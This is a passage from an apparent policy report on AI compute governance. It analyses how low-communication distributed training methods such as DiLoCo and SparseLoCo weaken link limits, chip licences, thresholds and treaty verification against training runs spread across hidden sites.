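A flexHEG could avoid part of this trade-off by requiring only one or two signatures to renew a licence, since the ceiling on training would still apply, but four or five to change the ceiling. No single government could then easily cut off another or raise the ceiling. Ansari rates shared approval of training runs as speculative and knows of no prototype. Nobody has settled who would choose the governments, how they would manage the keys or what would happen if one of them stopped responding.

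The other objection is that an off-switch creates a new security vulnerability. How serious this is depends on the design. Chips with Petrie's embedded off-switch accept no shutdown command, so a thief with the signing key could run them without permission but could not turn them off. A flexHEG that accepts new firmware is more exposed, because someone who stole enough keys could send firmware that disables it. Requiring keys from several governments reduces this risk, because the thief would have to steal from more than one.

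An attacker could also stop licensed chips without stealing anything, by disrupting the service that issues the licences. If licences last a week and operators renew them early, there are several days to restore the service. Half-day licences, which would be short enough to block the million-chip run, leave only a few hours before hospitals, banks and other users lose their AI systems. Operators could keep reserve licences for such an emergency, but a state that planned to leave the agreement could use them for training.

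## How distributed training reduces traffic between chips

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method that many later ones build on. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their prototype.

### DiLoCo step by step

1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each group trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, say 100, without contacting the others. Inside the group, the chips still exchange gradients at every step over their fast links.
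3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference, called the outer gradient, contains everything that has changed in the copy during the round.
4. The groups exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. Every group returns to the starting weights and applies the same averaged change. The copies are identical again, and the next round begins.

In symbols, if w_start is the list of weights at the start of a round and w_1 to w_M are the weights that M copies have reached by the end, then

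Δ = [(w_start − w_1) + (w_start − w_2) + … + (w_start − w_M)] / M

The simplest rule would be w_next = w_start − Δ, which averages the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produces a much better model than plain averaging.

DiLoCo is not mathematically equivalent to standard training. After the first local step, each copy calculates its gradients from slightly different weights, so a hundred separate steps followed by one average don't give the same result as a hundred joint steps. Reducing traffic this way may therefore make the trained model somewhat worse, and researchers can find out how much worse only by experiment.

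### How much traffic remains

The average traffic in each direction, in bytes per second, is

(weights × bits per value) / (8 × local steps × compression × seconds per step)

The 8 converts bits to bytes. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 16 bits per value and 6.2 seconds per step, standard training needs the 131 GB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated. Taking 100 local steps and then adding 100-fold compression gives:

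(405 × 10^9 × 16) / (8 × 100 × 1 × 6.2) ≈ 1.31 GB/s

(405 × 10^9 × 16) / (8 × 100 × 100 × 6.2) ≈ 13.1 MB/s

Developers can compress an update by using fewer bits for each value or by sending only the largest values. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, did both when they trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. They used a method called SparseLoCo, which *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* describes. In each block of 4,096 values, a site sends only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

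64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

This is a 73-fold reduction. Lidin and colleagues give a figure of more than 146, which is consistent with a comparison with 32-bit values. The site keeps what it left out of an update and adds it to the next one, a technique called error feedback, so that small changes are eventually sent.

Rounding alone reduces traffic much less. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues cut each value from 16 bits to 4, the model's prediction error rose by only 0.09%, but with 2 bits it rose by 32%. Covenant-72B was probably able to use 2 bits because its error feedback also carries rounding errors over to the next round.

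The next table applies the settings of several methods to the Llama example.

| Settings | Local steps | Compression, compared with 16 bits | Average traffic sent per pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 1 | 131 GB/s |
| Google's 2026 tests, with 4-bit values | 24 | 4 | 1.4 GB/s |
| DiLoCo with 500 local steps | 500 | 1 | 260 MB/s |
| Covenant-72B | 30 | 73 | 60 MB/s |
| Scher and Thiergart's cheater | 100 | 100 | 13.1 MB/s |

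Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet so far, used settings that reduce the traffic about 2,200-fold. Scher and Thiergart assumed a 10,000-fold reduction, which is about 4.5 times as large.

Slower pods also need less bandwidth, because each step takes them longer. Covenant-72B's sites had as few as eight chips each and took about 40 seconds per step, so by the same formula a site sent only about 1.6 MB/s on average. Every site downloaded the updates of all the others, so with about 17 sites contributing to each round, it received roughly 26 MB/s. Other designs send the updates to a central server, which returns a single average, or pass them around a ring, where each site sends almost twice the size of the update.

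An average can also hide large bursts. Basic DiLoCo sends nothing for most of a round and then everything at once, which is why Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm detected it so easily. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips continue training. In Google's 2026 tests there were 24 fragments, and each copy exchanged one of them at every step, which keeps the traffic low and fairly steady.

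### From small experiments to a 72-billion-weight model

The 2023 experiments used models with at most 400 million weights, which was very small even for the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that up to 500 local steps caused only a small loss of quality. Streaming DiLoCo then combined local steps with 4-bit values and cut the bandwidth about a hundredfold. A 2025 study of DiLoCo's scaling laws measured how its results change with the size of the model and the number of copies. Epoch AI concludes from that study that training with eight copies instead of one takes about 1.5 times as many operations to produce an equally good model.

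Google's newer results are better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, both in the standard way and as eight separate copies. The 9-billion-weight model averaged 68.0 on text tests when trained as separate copies and 67.8 with standard training. On image tests it averaged 55.3 as separate copies and 56.2 with standard training. The separate copies did worse on images at all three sizes, so the claim that the two methods perform equally well is slightly overstated, but the difference is small.

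Their version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets the copies train without waiting for one another. Each sends its fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and carries on if a copy is missing. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for standard training. Large companies therefore have a reason to adopt such methods even where their links are fast.

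Google also tried distributed training over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. The run was more than 20 times faster than standard training over the same distances. The technical paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because the standard run lacked the extra bandwidth that a company would reserve for a serious project.

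Covenant-72B is a much larger test. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with suitable hardware take part, and at least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. A blockchain scheme paid them after a validator checked whether their updates improved the model. In each round, the sites trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run over the internet with a model about a seventh of the size.

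The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained on different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls the new model "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Still, the results are strong evidence that infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges can produce a sound model of this size.

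### A few huge sites or many small ones

People use "distributed training" for two different things. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) suggests keeping the term for a single organisation that trains a model across several distant sites. It uses "decentralised training" for many independent contributors who pool their chips without a central coordinator. Both can use DiLoCo, but they have reached very different scales.

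Distributed training has already produced leading models. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, and expect more because it is hard to get enough electricity for a giant data centre in one place. But these two models don't show that slow links are enough to train a leading model, because the companies can afford very fast fibre between their sites and have not published how far apart the sites were. The best public evidence for training over slow links between large sites is still Google's test on a model with 12 billion weights.

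Decentralised runs use slow links, but they are much smaller. The table gives their estimated size, based on the usual rule of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Hardware | Weights | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 17 sites at a time, typically with eight B200s each | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
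| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 48 separate A100s in five data centres | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest training run over the internet so far by amount of computation. Cruz claims the record for Orion-100B in the paper *Orion-100B*, but this could only be true by number of weights. Even that is doubtful, because 0G, a company that promotes a rival system called DiLoCoX, lists DiLoCoX at 107 billion weights. Orion-100B ran for only about two days, to test whether the system worked. At its speed of 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B.

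### Copies that drift apart

With more local steps per round, the copies of the model can drift further apart, so their average is a worse approximation of what joint training would have produced.

Adding copies makes this worse. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the outer gradients of different copies are almost at right angles. The average of M such gradients of equal length is shorter by a factor of about √M, so with 16 copies the model moves only about a quarter as far. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately. In a test with 16 copies of a small model, this raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. Eight copies reached 37.6, so some of the loss remained, although text scores were about the same. The researchers expect larger models and more training data to reduce the difference.

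Epoch AI's estimate gives an idea of what a very large number of copies might cost. If every eightfold increase multiplies the computation needed by 1.5, then 10,000 copies need about six times as much as standard training. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, which would make 128 pods of 128 chips:

1.5^(log 128 / log 8) ≈ 2.6

A developer with that many pods would thus need about 2.6 times as many operations to get the same result. This is a naive extrapolation, and Google's results at eight copies suggest that the real penalty could be smaller. But Google tested at most 16 copies, and Covenant-72B combined at most 20 in a round.

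The copies don't all have to exchange data with one another. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each copy send a small selection of its weights to a few others, with new partners every round. For the same traffic, a copy can send 6.25% of its weights to two partners or 3.125% to four. Sending less to more partners limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew. The main comparison used 32 copies of a model with only 134 million weights, so it's too early to tell whether this would help with a large model.

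### Memory at each site

In DiLoCo, every group of chips has to hold the whole model and the records that training needs. At 16 bytes per weight, Covenant-72B takes up about 1.15 TB, and eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of memory. The values left over from compression also need space, so the developers moved them to the server's ordinary memory while the chips trained and swapped them with other training records for each exchange.

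This becomes a serious limit for the largest models. Lucid Computing estimates that Anthropic's Fable has six trillion weights. At 8 to 16 bytes per weight, training a model of that size takes 48 to 96 TB of memory, about as much as four to seven GB200 racks have. A developer confined to pods of one rack could not train such a model with DiLoCo alone.

Developers can instead split the model between sites with pipeline parallelism. The sites then have to exchange activations constantly, but developers have recently become much better at compressing them. Cruz's team shrank them 64-fold, from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB per transfer, and trained at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report a roughly hundredfold reduction for Pluralis-8B, which they divided into seven parts. That run reached 63% of the efficiency of ordinary training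 on H100s, even though machines joined or left more than 1,200 times in 40 days.

Splitting a model gets relatively easier as it grows. If a developer doubles the width of each layer, the activations double in size but the computation roughly quadruples, so the chips spend less of their time waiting for data. But these runs still used fast internet connections. Orion-100B's machines could typically upload at 856 Mb/s, hundreds of times the 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed. They had already allowed for hundredfold compression of activations when they calculated that limit.

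### Reinforcement learning and training only some of the weights

Reinforcement learning needs little communication because most of the work is generating attempts, and the machines that do this don't have to exchange gradients. They only receive the current weights and send back text. For a model with 32 billion weights, a full set of weights is 64 GB at 16 bits each, while an attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 20 KB.

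The weights don't have to be up to date either. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines generate attempts with a version of the model that is often two to five updates old, so new weights can arrive in the background. Epoch AI describes how the company Prime Intellect did this in INTELLECT-2, with more than 800 machines and a model of 32 billion weights. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI also considers this kind of work easier to spread out than pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

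The quality of the resulting model is less certain. Kryś and colleagues mention later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be the reinforcement learning rather than the distance between machines. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

Partial-weight training, of which LoRA is the most common form, saves traffic by changing fewer numbers. With LoRA, the developer trains two thin tables for each large table of weights and adds their product to it. For a table of 16,384 by 16,384, two thin tables with 16 columns and 16 rows contain:

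2 × 16,384 × 16 ≈ 524,000 numbers, instead of 268 million

This is about 0.2% of the original. If the same share applied to all of Llama 3.1 405B, exchanging gradients at every step would take about 260 MB/s instead of 131 GB/s. With 100 local steps between exchanges, it would take 2.6 MB/s even without compression. LoRA works well for adapting a finished model to a new task, but it is a poor substitute for pre-training because it needs a good model to start from.

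### How far these runs are from the 2026 frontier

Even modest projects in ordinary data centres now use more training computation than Covenant-72B did. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open research project that in August 2026 began training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of which are used for each token. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), gives the planned total as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 GB200 racks, which is more than five times Covenant-72B's total. At the 8-bit speed assumed earlier for a pod, a single GB200 rack could match Covenant-72B's total in about 40 days.

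Leading companies' training runs are much larger. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, which came out that July. It also found that the largest training runs overall were growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use about ten times as much computation as Grok 4 did, and roughly 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

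Decentralised runs have grown faster, by about 20 times a year since 2020, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, around $30 billion, could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

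Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle and considers internet training at frontier scale technically feasible. Nobody has demonstrated this, and the savings from different methods may not combine as well in a very large model. The largest internet training runs so far have been small, and Covenant-72B typically used only about 135 chips at a time. But this is weak evidence against feasibility, because the companies with hundreds of thousands of chips can build fast links and have had little reason to train over slow ones.

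## How better distributed training changes the case for each measure

The argument for acting on data centres first, and on chips later, depends on four claims:

1. Training one model across many pods requires far more traffic between them than answering users does.
2. Governments can have limits on this traffic installed at the first sites within months.
3. Hardened chips will take years to develop and to replace the old ones.
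4. Training will still need much more traffic than inference when the hardened chips arrive.

If all four are true, slow links can restrain training while engineers work on something more durable. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* supports a stricter version of this plan, because its author doubts that limits on communication would do much alone, especially against reinforcement learning. It suggests three further checks: proof that declared inference accounts for more than 95% of a server's computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or recomputation that leaves less than 0.01% of the output unexplained. Any one of them would probably gain at least a year. By then, governments might have spent two years developing verification and be ready to introduce secure chips. But two years is near the fast end of CNAS's estimate for developing hardened chips, and it leaves no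 time to replace the old ones.

The first three claims are fairly well supported. The difference in traffic is large for pre-training, though not for reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart rate link limits as highly feasible within two years. Chip-level controls take years, with the possible exception of licences delivered through firmware. Those licences may not work on older chips, many of which lack the firmware features that a licence check needs. The claim that the difference in traffic will last is much less certain.

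### How long the difference in traffic could last

In the Llama 3.1 405B example, the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart assume cuts the ratio of training traffic to inference traffic from 1.5 million to:

13.1 MB/s / 85 KB/s ≈ 150

A link just fast enough for inference would then make the training run take about 150 times as long, which is still a strong deterrent. A further 150-fold saving would remove the deterrent completely. The limit would lose most of its value before that, since some developers might accept a run that takes five times as long.

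Newer hardware leaves less room: in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's example with DeepSeek-R1, the same saving leaves a ratio of only nine.

Operators could recover some of the difference by compressing users' text to about three bits per token. The next table gives the ratio with and without this compression.

| Reduction in training traffic | Llama, 17 bits per token | Llama, 3 bits | DeepSeek-R1, 16 bits | DeepSeek-R1, 3 bits |
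|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 million | 8.7 million | 93,000 | 500,000 |
| 2,200-fold (Covenant-72B) | 700 | 4,000 | 42 | 225 |
| 10,000-fold (Scher and Thiergart's cheater) | 150 | 870 | 9 | 50 |
| 100,000-fold | 15 | 87 | 0.9 | 5 |

Operators can make the ratio five or six times larger by compressing the text, but they can do this only once, whereas developers can keep looking for ways to reduce training traffic.

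How long the limit stays useful depends on how quickly developers find further ways to reduce training traffic. For DeepSeek-R1, with well-compressed text and the savings that Covenant-72B has already demonstrated, the limit slows training by a factor of 225. If a limit is worth having as long as it slows training at least tenfold, training traffic can fall by another factor of about 22 before this limit stops being useful. On the fastest schedule, companies develop hardened chips in 18 months, and two years later these chips provide 84% of computing power. The slower schedules add together CNAS's estimates of how long the chips will take to develop and to spread.

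| Time until hardened chips are widespread | Yearly reduction in training traffic that the limit could withstand |
|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 2.4-fold |
| 5.5 years | 1.8-fold |
| 8 years | 1.5-fold |

The first DiLoCo experiments reduced traffic about 500-fold in 2023, and Covenant-72B reduced it 2,200-fold in 2026, an improvement of a little less than twofold a year. At this pace, the limit would hold throughout the fastest schedule and almost to the end of the middle one, but would fail well before the end of the slowest. Two results are a poor basis for a trend, and these come from very different models. Covenant-72B is about 180 times the size of the largest model in the 2023 experiments, so much of the progress was in making the methods work at scale.

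Scher and Thiergart think better distributed training is unlikely to close the gap, although they expect governments will have to adjust the limit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* is more pessimistic. It gives no fundamental reason why training must always need more communication than inference, and it warns that AI systems might quickly find better algorithms.

The pessimistic view is right in theory, but it doesn't give developers a practical method. Anyone who has the model's current weights can calculate the gradient from the training text, so the gradient contains no more information than the text does. In the Llama example, each pod processes only 278 KB of text per step, or 45 KB/s, well below Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s. But a pod that received the text instead of the gradient would have to repeat the calculation itself, so the pods would gain nothing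 by sharing the work.

Developers might also stop needing the traffic. Scher and Thiergart mention a future in which most of the cost of training goes into generating high-quality synthetic data. That work is inference, so a link limit would allow it.

### Where a limit sits and what it limits

If better distributed training removes the difference in network traffic between training and other workloads, building a limit on data transfer speed into chips instead of applying it to network cables won't restore that difference. It therefore helps to consider where a limit applies separately from what it limits.

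| | Limits traffic between pods | Limits or checks what the chips do in total |
|---|---|---|
| **In the data centre** | Slow cables and limiters. Available soon, but weaker as training needs less traffic. | Inspection, power readings and recomputation. Partly available, but harder to apply to many small sites. |
| **In the chip** | Fixed sets. Years away, and weaker for the same reason. | Metering and licences. Mostly years away and independent of traffic, but someone has to add up the use of many chips. |

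Scher and Thiergart's assessment supports this division. They list link limits and some ways of using a flexHEG to recognise training among the methods that depend on how developers currently train models. They expect recomputation, inspectors who can read the code, and the general flexHEG approach to remain relevant if training changes. Both lists include measures in the data centre and on the chip.

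A fixed set built into silicon is the hardest of these measures to justify, because it would become common just when the difference in traffic might be disappearing, and nobody could tighten it afterwards. Rahman (2026) is more hopeful in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which describes fixed sets as directly blocking the communication that DiLoCo needs. Only a very strict fixed set could do this, because Rahman's own model has sites training together over ordinary internet connections, which are far slower than the 1 GB/s in the Bureau of Industry and Security's example.

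Limits on total operations hold up much better, because low-communication training usually increases the number of operations a developer needs. If a run over 128 pods needs 2.6 times as many, as the rough extrapolation from Epoch AI's estimate suggests, then under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP the result would only be as good as a model from standard training with:

10^25 / 2.6 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Distributed training therefore makes a ceiling on operations slightly stricter, while it makes a ceiling on traffic looser.

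The operations in a distributed training run are difficult to add up. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies so that no company has a reportable run on its machines. Every chip's meter may be correct, but the regulator still has to discover that the readings belong to one model. It could learn this from the log that Petrie and Aarne propose, as long as updates travel only between chips that keep the log. With simpler licences, the regulator would have to find out which licence holders are working together.

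Cloud companies could do some of this now. Ansari describes a proposal in which the companies check customers' identities, count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise an alarm when the count reaches set fractions of a threshold. They would not need to look at customers' data or code. A customer could still divide the work among several companies, so the companies would have to share their counts. Nobody would count the chip-hours of developers who own their chips.

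Power readings don't depend on traffic either, but they reveal less about small sites. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day. That is an average of 150 kW, which many ordinary businesses also use. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Methods for recognising training from a cloud company's records also become less accurate when developers spread a run over several companies.

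Recomputation works better against low-communication training than a speed limit does. MIRI's system checks the content of traffic, so an undeclared update can fail the check even if it is small. But the method requires installing taps at every site, and it can't find undeclared sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They expect that if dangerous training needed fewer chips, finding hidden sites would become impractical before the other measures failed. They expect control of known facilities to keep working, because inspectors can monitor each chip and cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips should also continue to work, since only a few companies make them.

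### Sites too small to register

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place or on one fast network would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a single unregistered group of chips this size poses little threat.

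Rahman concludes from a computer model that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds by linking many sites that are each too small to need registration.

This is a prediction that nobody has shown in practice. Rahman based the main estimates of lost efficiency on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to much larger runs. Rahman's model also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and can keep the project secret for up to two years. However, Covenant-72B, which appeared after Rahman first built the model, did better than several of its assumptions. The general conclusion is plausible, but the estimates for the largest runs are very uncertain.

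MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how this gap in the treaty arose. The drafters defined a networked cluster partly by connections faster than 25 Gb/s because they assumed ordinary internet connections were too slow for training. The treaty also covered any chips working together, so it already prohibited distributed training. But an owner whose small site was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

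MIRI's remedy is to add a memory threshold. A group of chips now counts as a cluster if it exceeds 16 H100s in either processing speed or memory (1,280 GB). With less memory at each site, a developer using DiLoCo has to train a smaller model or split it between sites, which wastes computing power. Rahman estimates that the new threshold would require about five times as many sites for an equally good model and raise the cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half. MIRI's earlier summary said the cost would nearly double.

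Rahman expects the threshold to spare ordinary research machines, including servers with eight chips and 640 GB of memory, which is how much eight H100s have. But eight of the newer B200s have about 1.5 TB, so a university that bought one standard B200 server would have to register it.

The other main remedies are to track chips and to encourage whistleblowers. A register of chips is particularly useful because distributed training needs more chips than training in one place. If the chips also reported their location, authorities could visit the sites and would have a warning when a large number stopped reporting. The table lists a weakness of each remedy and Rahman's rating of how effective it would be.

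| Remedy | Against private groups | Against states | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Misses old chips that nobody has registered |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | A state can threaten or carefully select its staff |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Raises the cost of cheating but doesn't prevent it |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Inspectors need to know where to go |

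Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Rahman models them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. A government could also reward people who report illegal training runs.

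Such programmes work better against large operations, because every site needs people to install and repair the machines. If each worker has a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does so is:

100 workers: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

500 workers: 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and a military project with hand-picked staff might face a much lower risk. Smaller training runs also need fewer people, so whistleblowers offer the least protection where the training threshold is lowest.

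Rahman doesn't recommend slowing everyone's internet connections or looking for training in internet traffic. Slower connections would burden the whole population, and a capable developer could evade the monitoring. Limiting links inside a known data centre is different, because inspectors can reach the cables.

### Proposals that combine measures

Because each kind of measure has a different weakness, most detailed proposals use several. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine technical limits, tracking of chips and their users, and legal controls on production and exports. They compare these to the legs of a tripod, which is likely to fall over if one is missing.

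Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, have nearly the opposite aim. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features in AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with checks of declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

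The difference matters if some measures are likely to fail. If each of the tripod's three legs has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all three work is only 0.8^3, or about 51%. If six independent layers each have just a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98%.

Real layers are not that independent, especially against distributed training. A tap or a power sensor detects nothing at a site that inspectors don't know about, and interviewers need to know whom to question. Baker and colleagues do say that a verifier must rule out large, decentralised collections of chips. For hidden sites, their technical layers rely on tamper-proof chips and servers that work only if the owner complies with the rules, and these don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make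 substantial progress. Governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence soonest, but they describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

Under the draft treaty, governments would first find the existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and give inspectors continuing physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would let owners use their chips for more purposes with fewer inspections.

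| | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on links | Yes, with other measures | No, taps check the content instead | Yes, with other measures |
| Total computation | Ceilings in the chip and offline licences | Declared work must account for the chips' capacity | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Hidden sites | Mostly prevention, by tracking chips and users | Secure chips, staff reports and intelligence | Intelligence, inspections and registration of small clusters |
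| What can start first | Registers and export controls | Measures that rely on people | Finding chips and sending inspectors |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these three, and found that they focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. According to their comparison, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, has no measure for detecting hidden sites. That omission is serious if finding such sites is the first thing to become impractical.

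The treaty's low threshold also makes link limits less important. At 8-bit precision, a single GB200 rack could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 weeks without communicating with any other rack. Inspectors would therefore have to check what happens inside each rack, even if its outside links were very slow.

The treaty deals with progress in distributed training more directly than the other two plans. It would restrict research that endangers verification as well as research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Low-communication training is an obvious candidate for restriction, and stopping work on it could keep the difference in traffic from shrinking. But researchers have already published the most important methods. Companies also have ordinary reasons to develop them, such as coping with broken chips or finding enough electricity, so a ban would be unpopular and hard to define.

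### Whether governments can control distributed training at all

Some people conclude that technical progress will defeat any such scheme, and Kryś and colleagues describe the developments that make this view attractive. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the participants' machines would coordinate the training among themselves, with no company in charge. If a government seized some of the chips, the remaining machines could reorganise and continue. As of 2025, no training system was fully decentralised, but several developers were working towards one.

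Distributed training still needs chips. Kryś and colleagues expect companies with huge numbers of them to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any useful method that a decentralised project invents. If they are right, export controls would remain relevant. This is a good argument if governments mainly want to restrain the leading developers, whose data centres are hard to hide, but a weaker one if they want to prevent everyone from crossing a fixed threshold, because a project far behind the leaders can still cross it.

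Chip-level controls are another response to distributed training, because a licence check works the same way in a known data centre, a warehouse or a peer-to-peer network. Scher and Thiergart see this as a particular advantage of flexHEGs, since governments could rely on sufficiently secure chips without knowing where they were. Petrie and colleagues are more cautious and still want a register and occasional visits. Even so, of the four kinds of measure, only a limit on total operations inside the chip could restrain a site nobody has found. The spread of distributed training therefore strengthens the case for developing metering and licences, but does not make them available sooner.

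Until they do, governments depend on finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. *Is a pause enforceable? New paper out*, a forum post about their paper, gives the same number as the probable breaking point for enforcement. A pause looks enforceable as long as the forbidden training needs more chips than that, though deliberate concealment could make the number higher. But 10,000 H100s, at 400 trillion operations per second each, can perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days:

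10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Even without distributed training, a site at the edge of what satellites can detect could reach the EU's threshold in a month. Distributed training makes this problem worse by letting several such sites work on a larger model. Better algorithms also make it worse by reducing the computation needed for a given capability.

The number of chips missing when an agreement begins therefore matters a great deal. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Many are probably in ordinary commercial use, and governments could find out much more than a research group working from public sources. Registering chips doesn't require new silicon or an agreed speed limit, but it gets harder each year that companies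 sell untracked chips.
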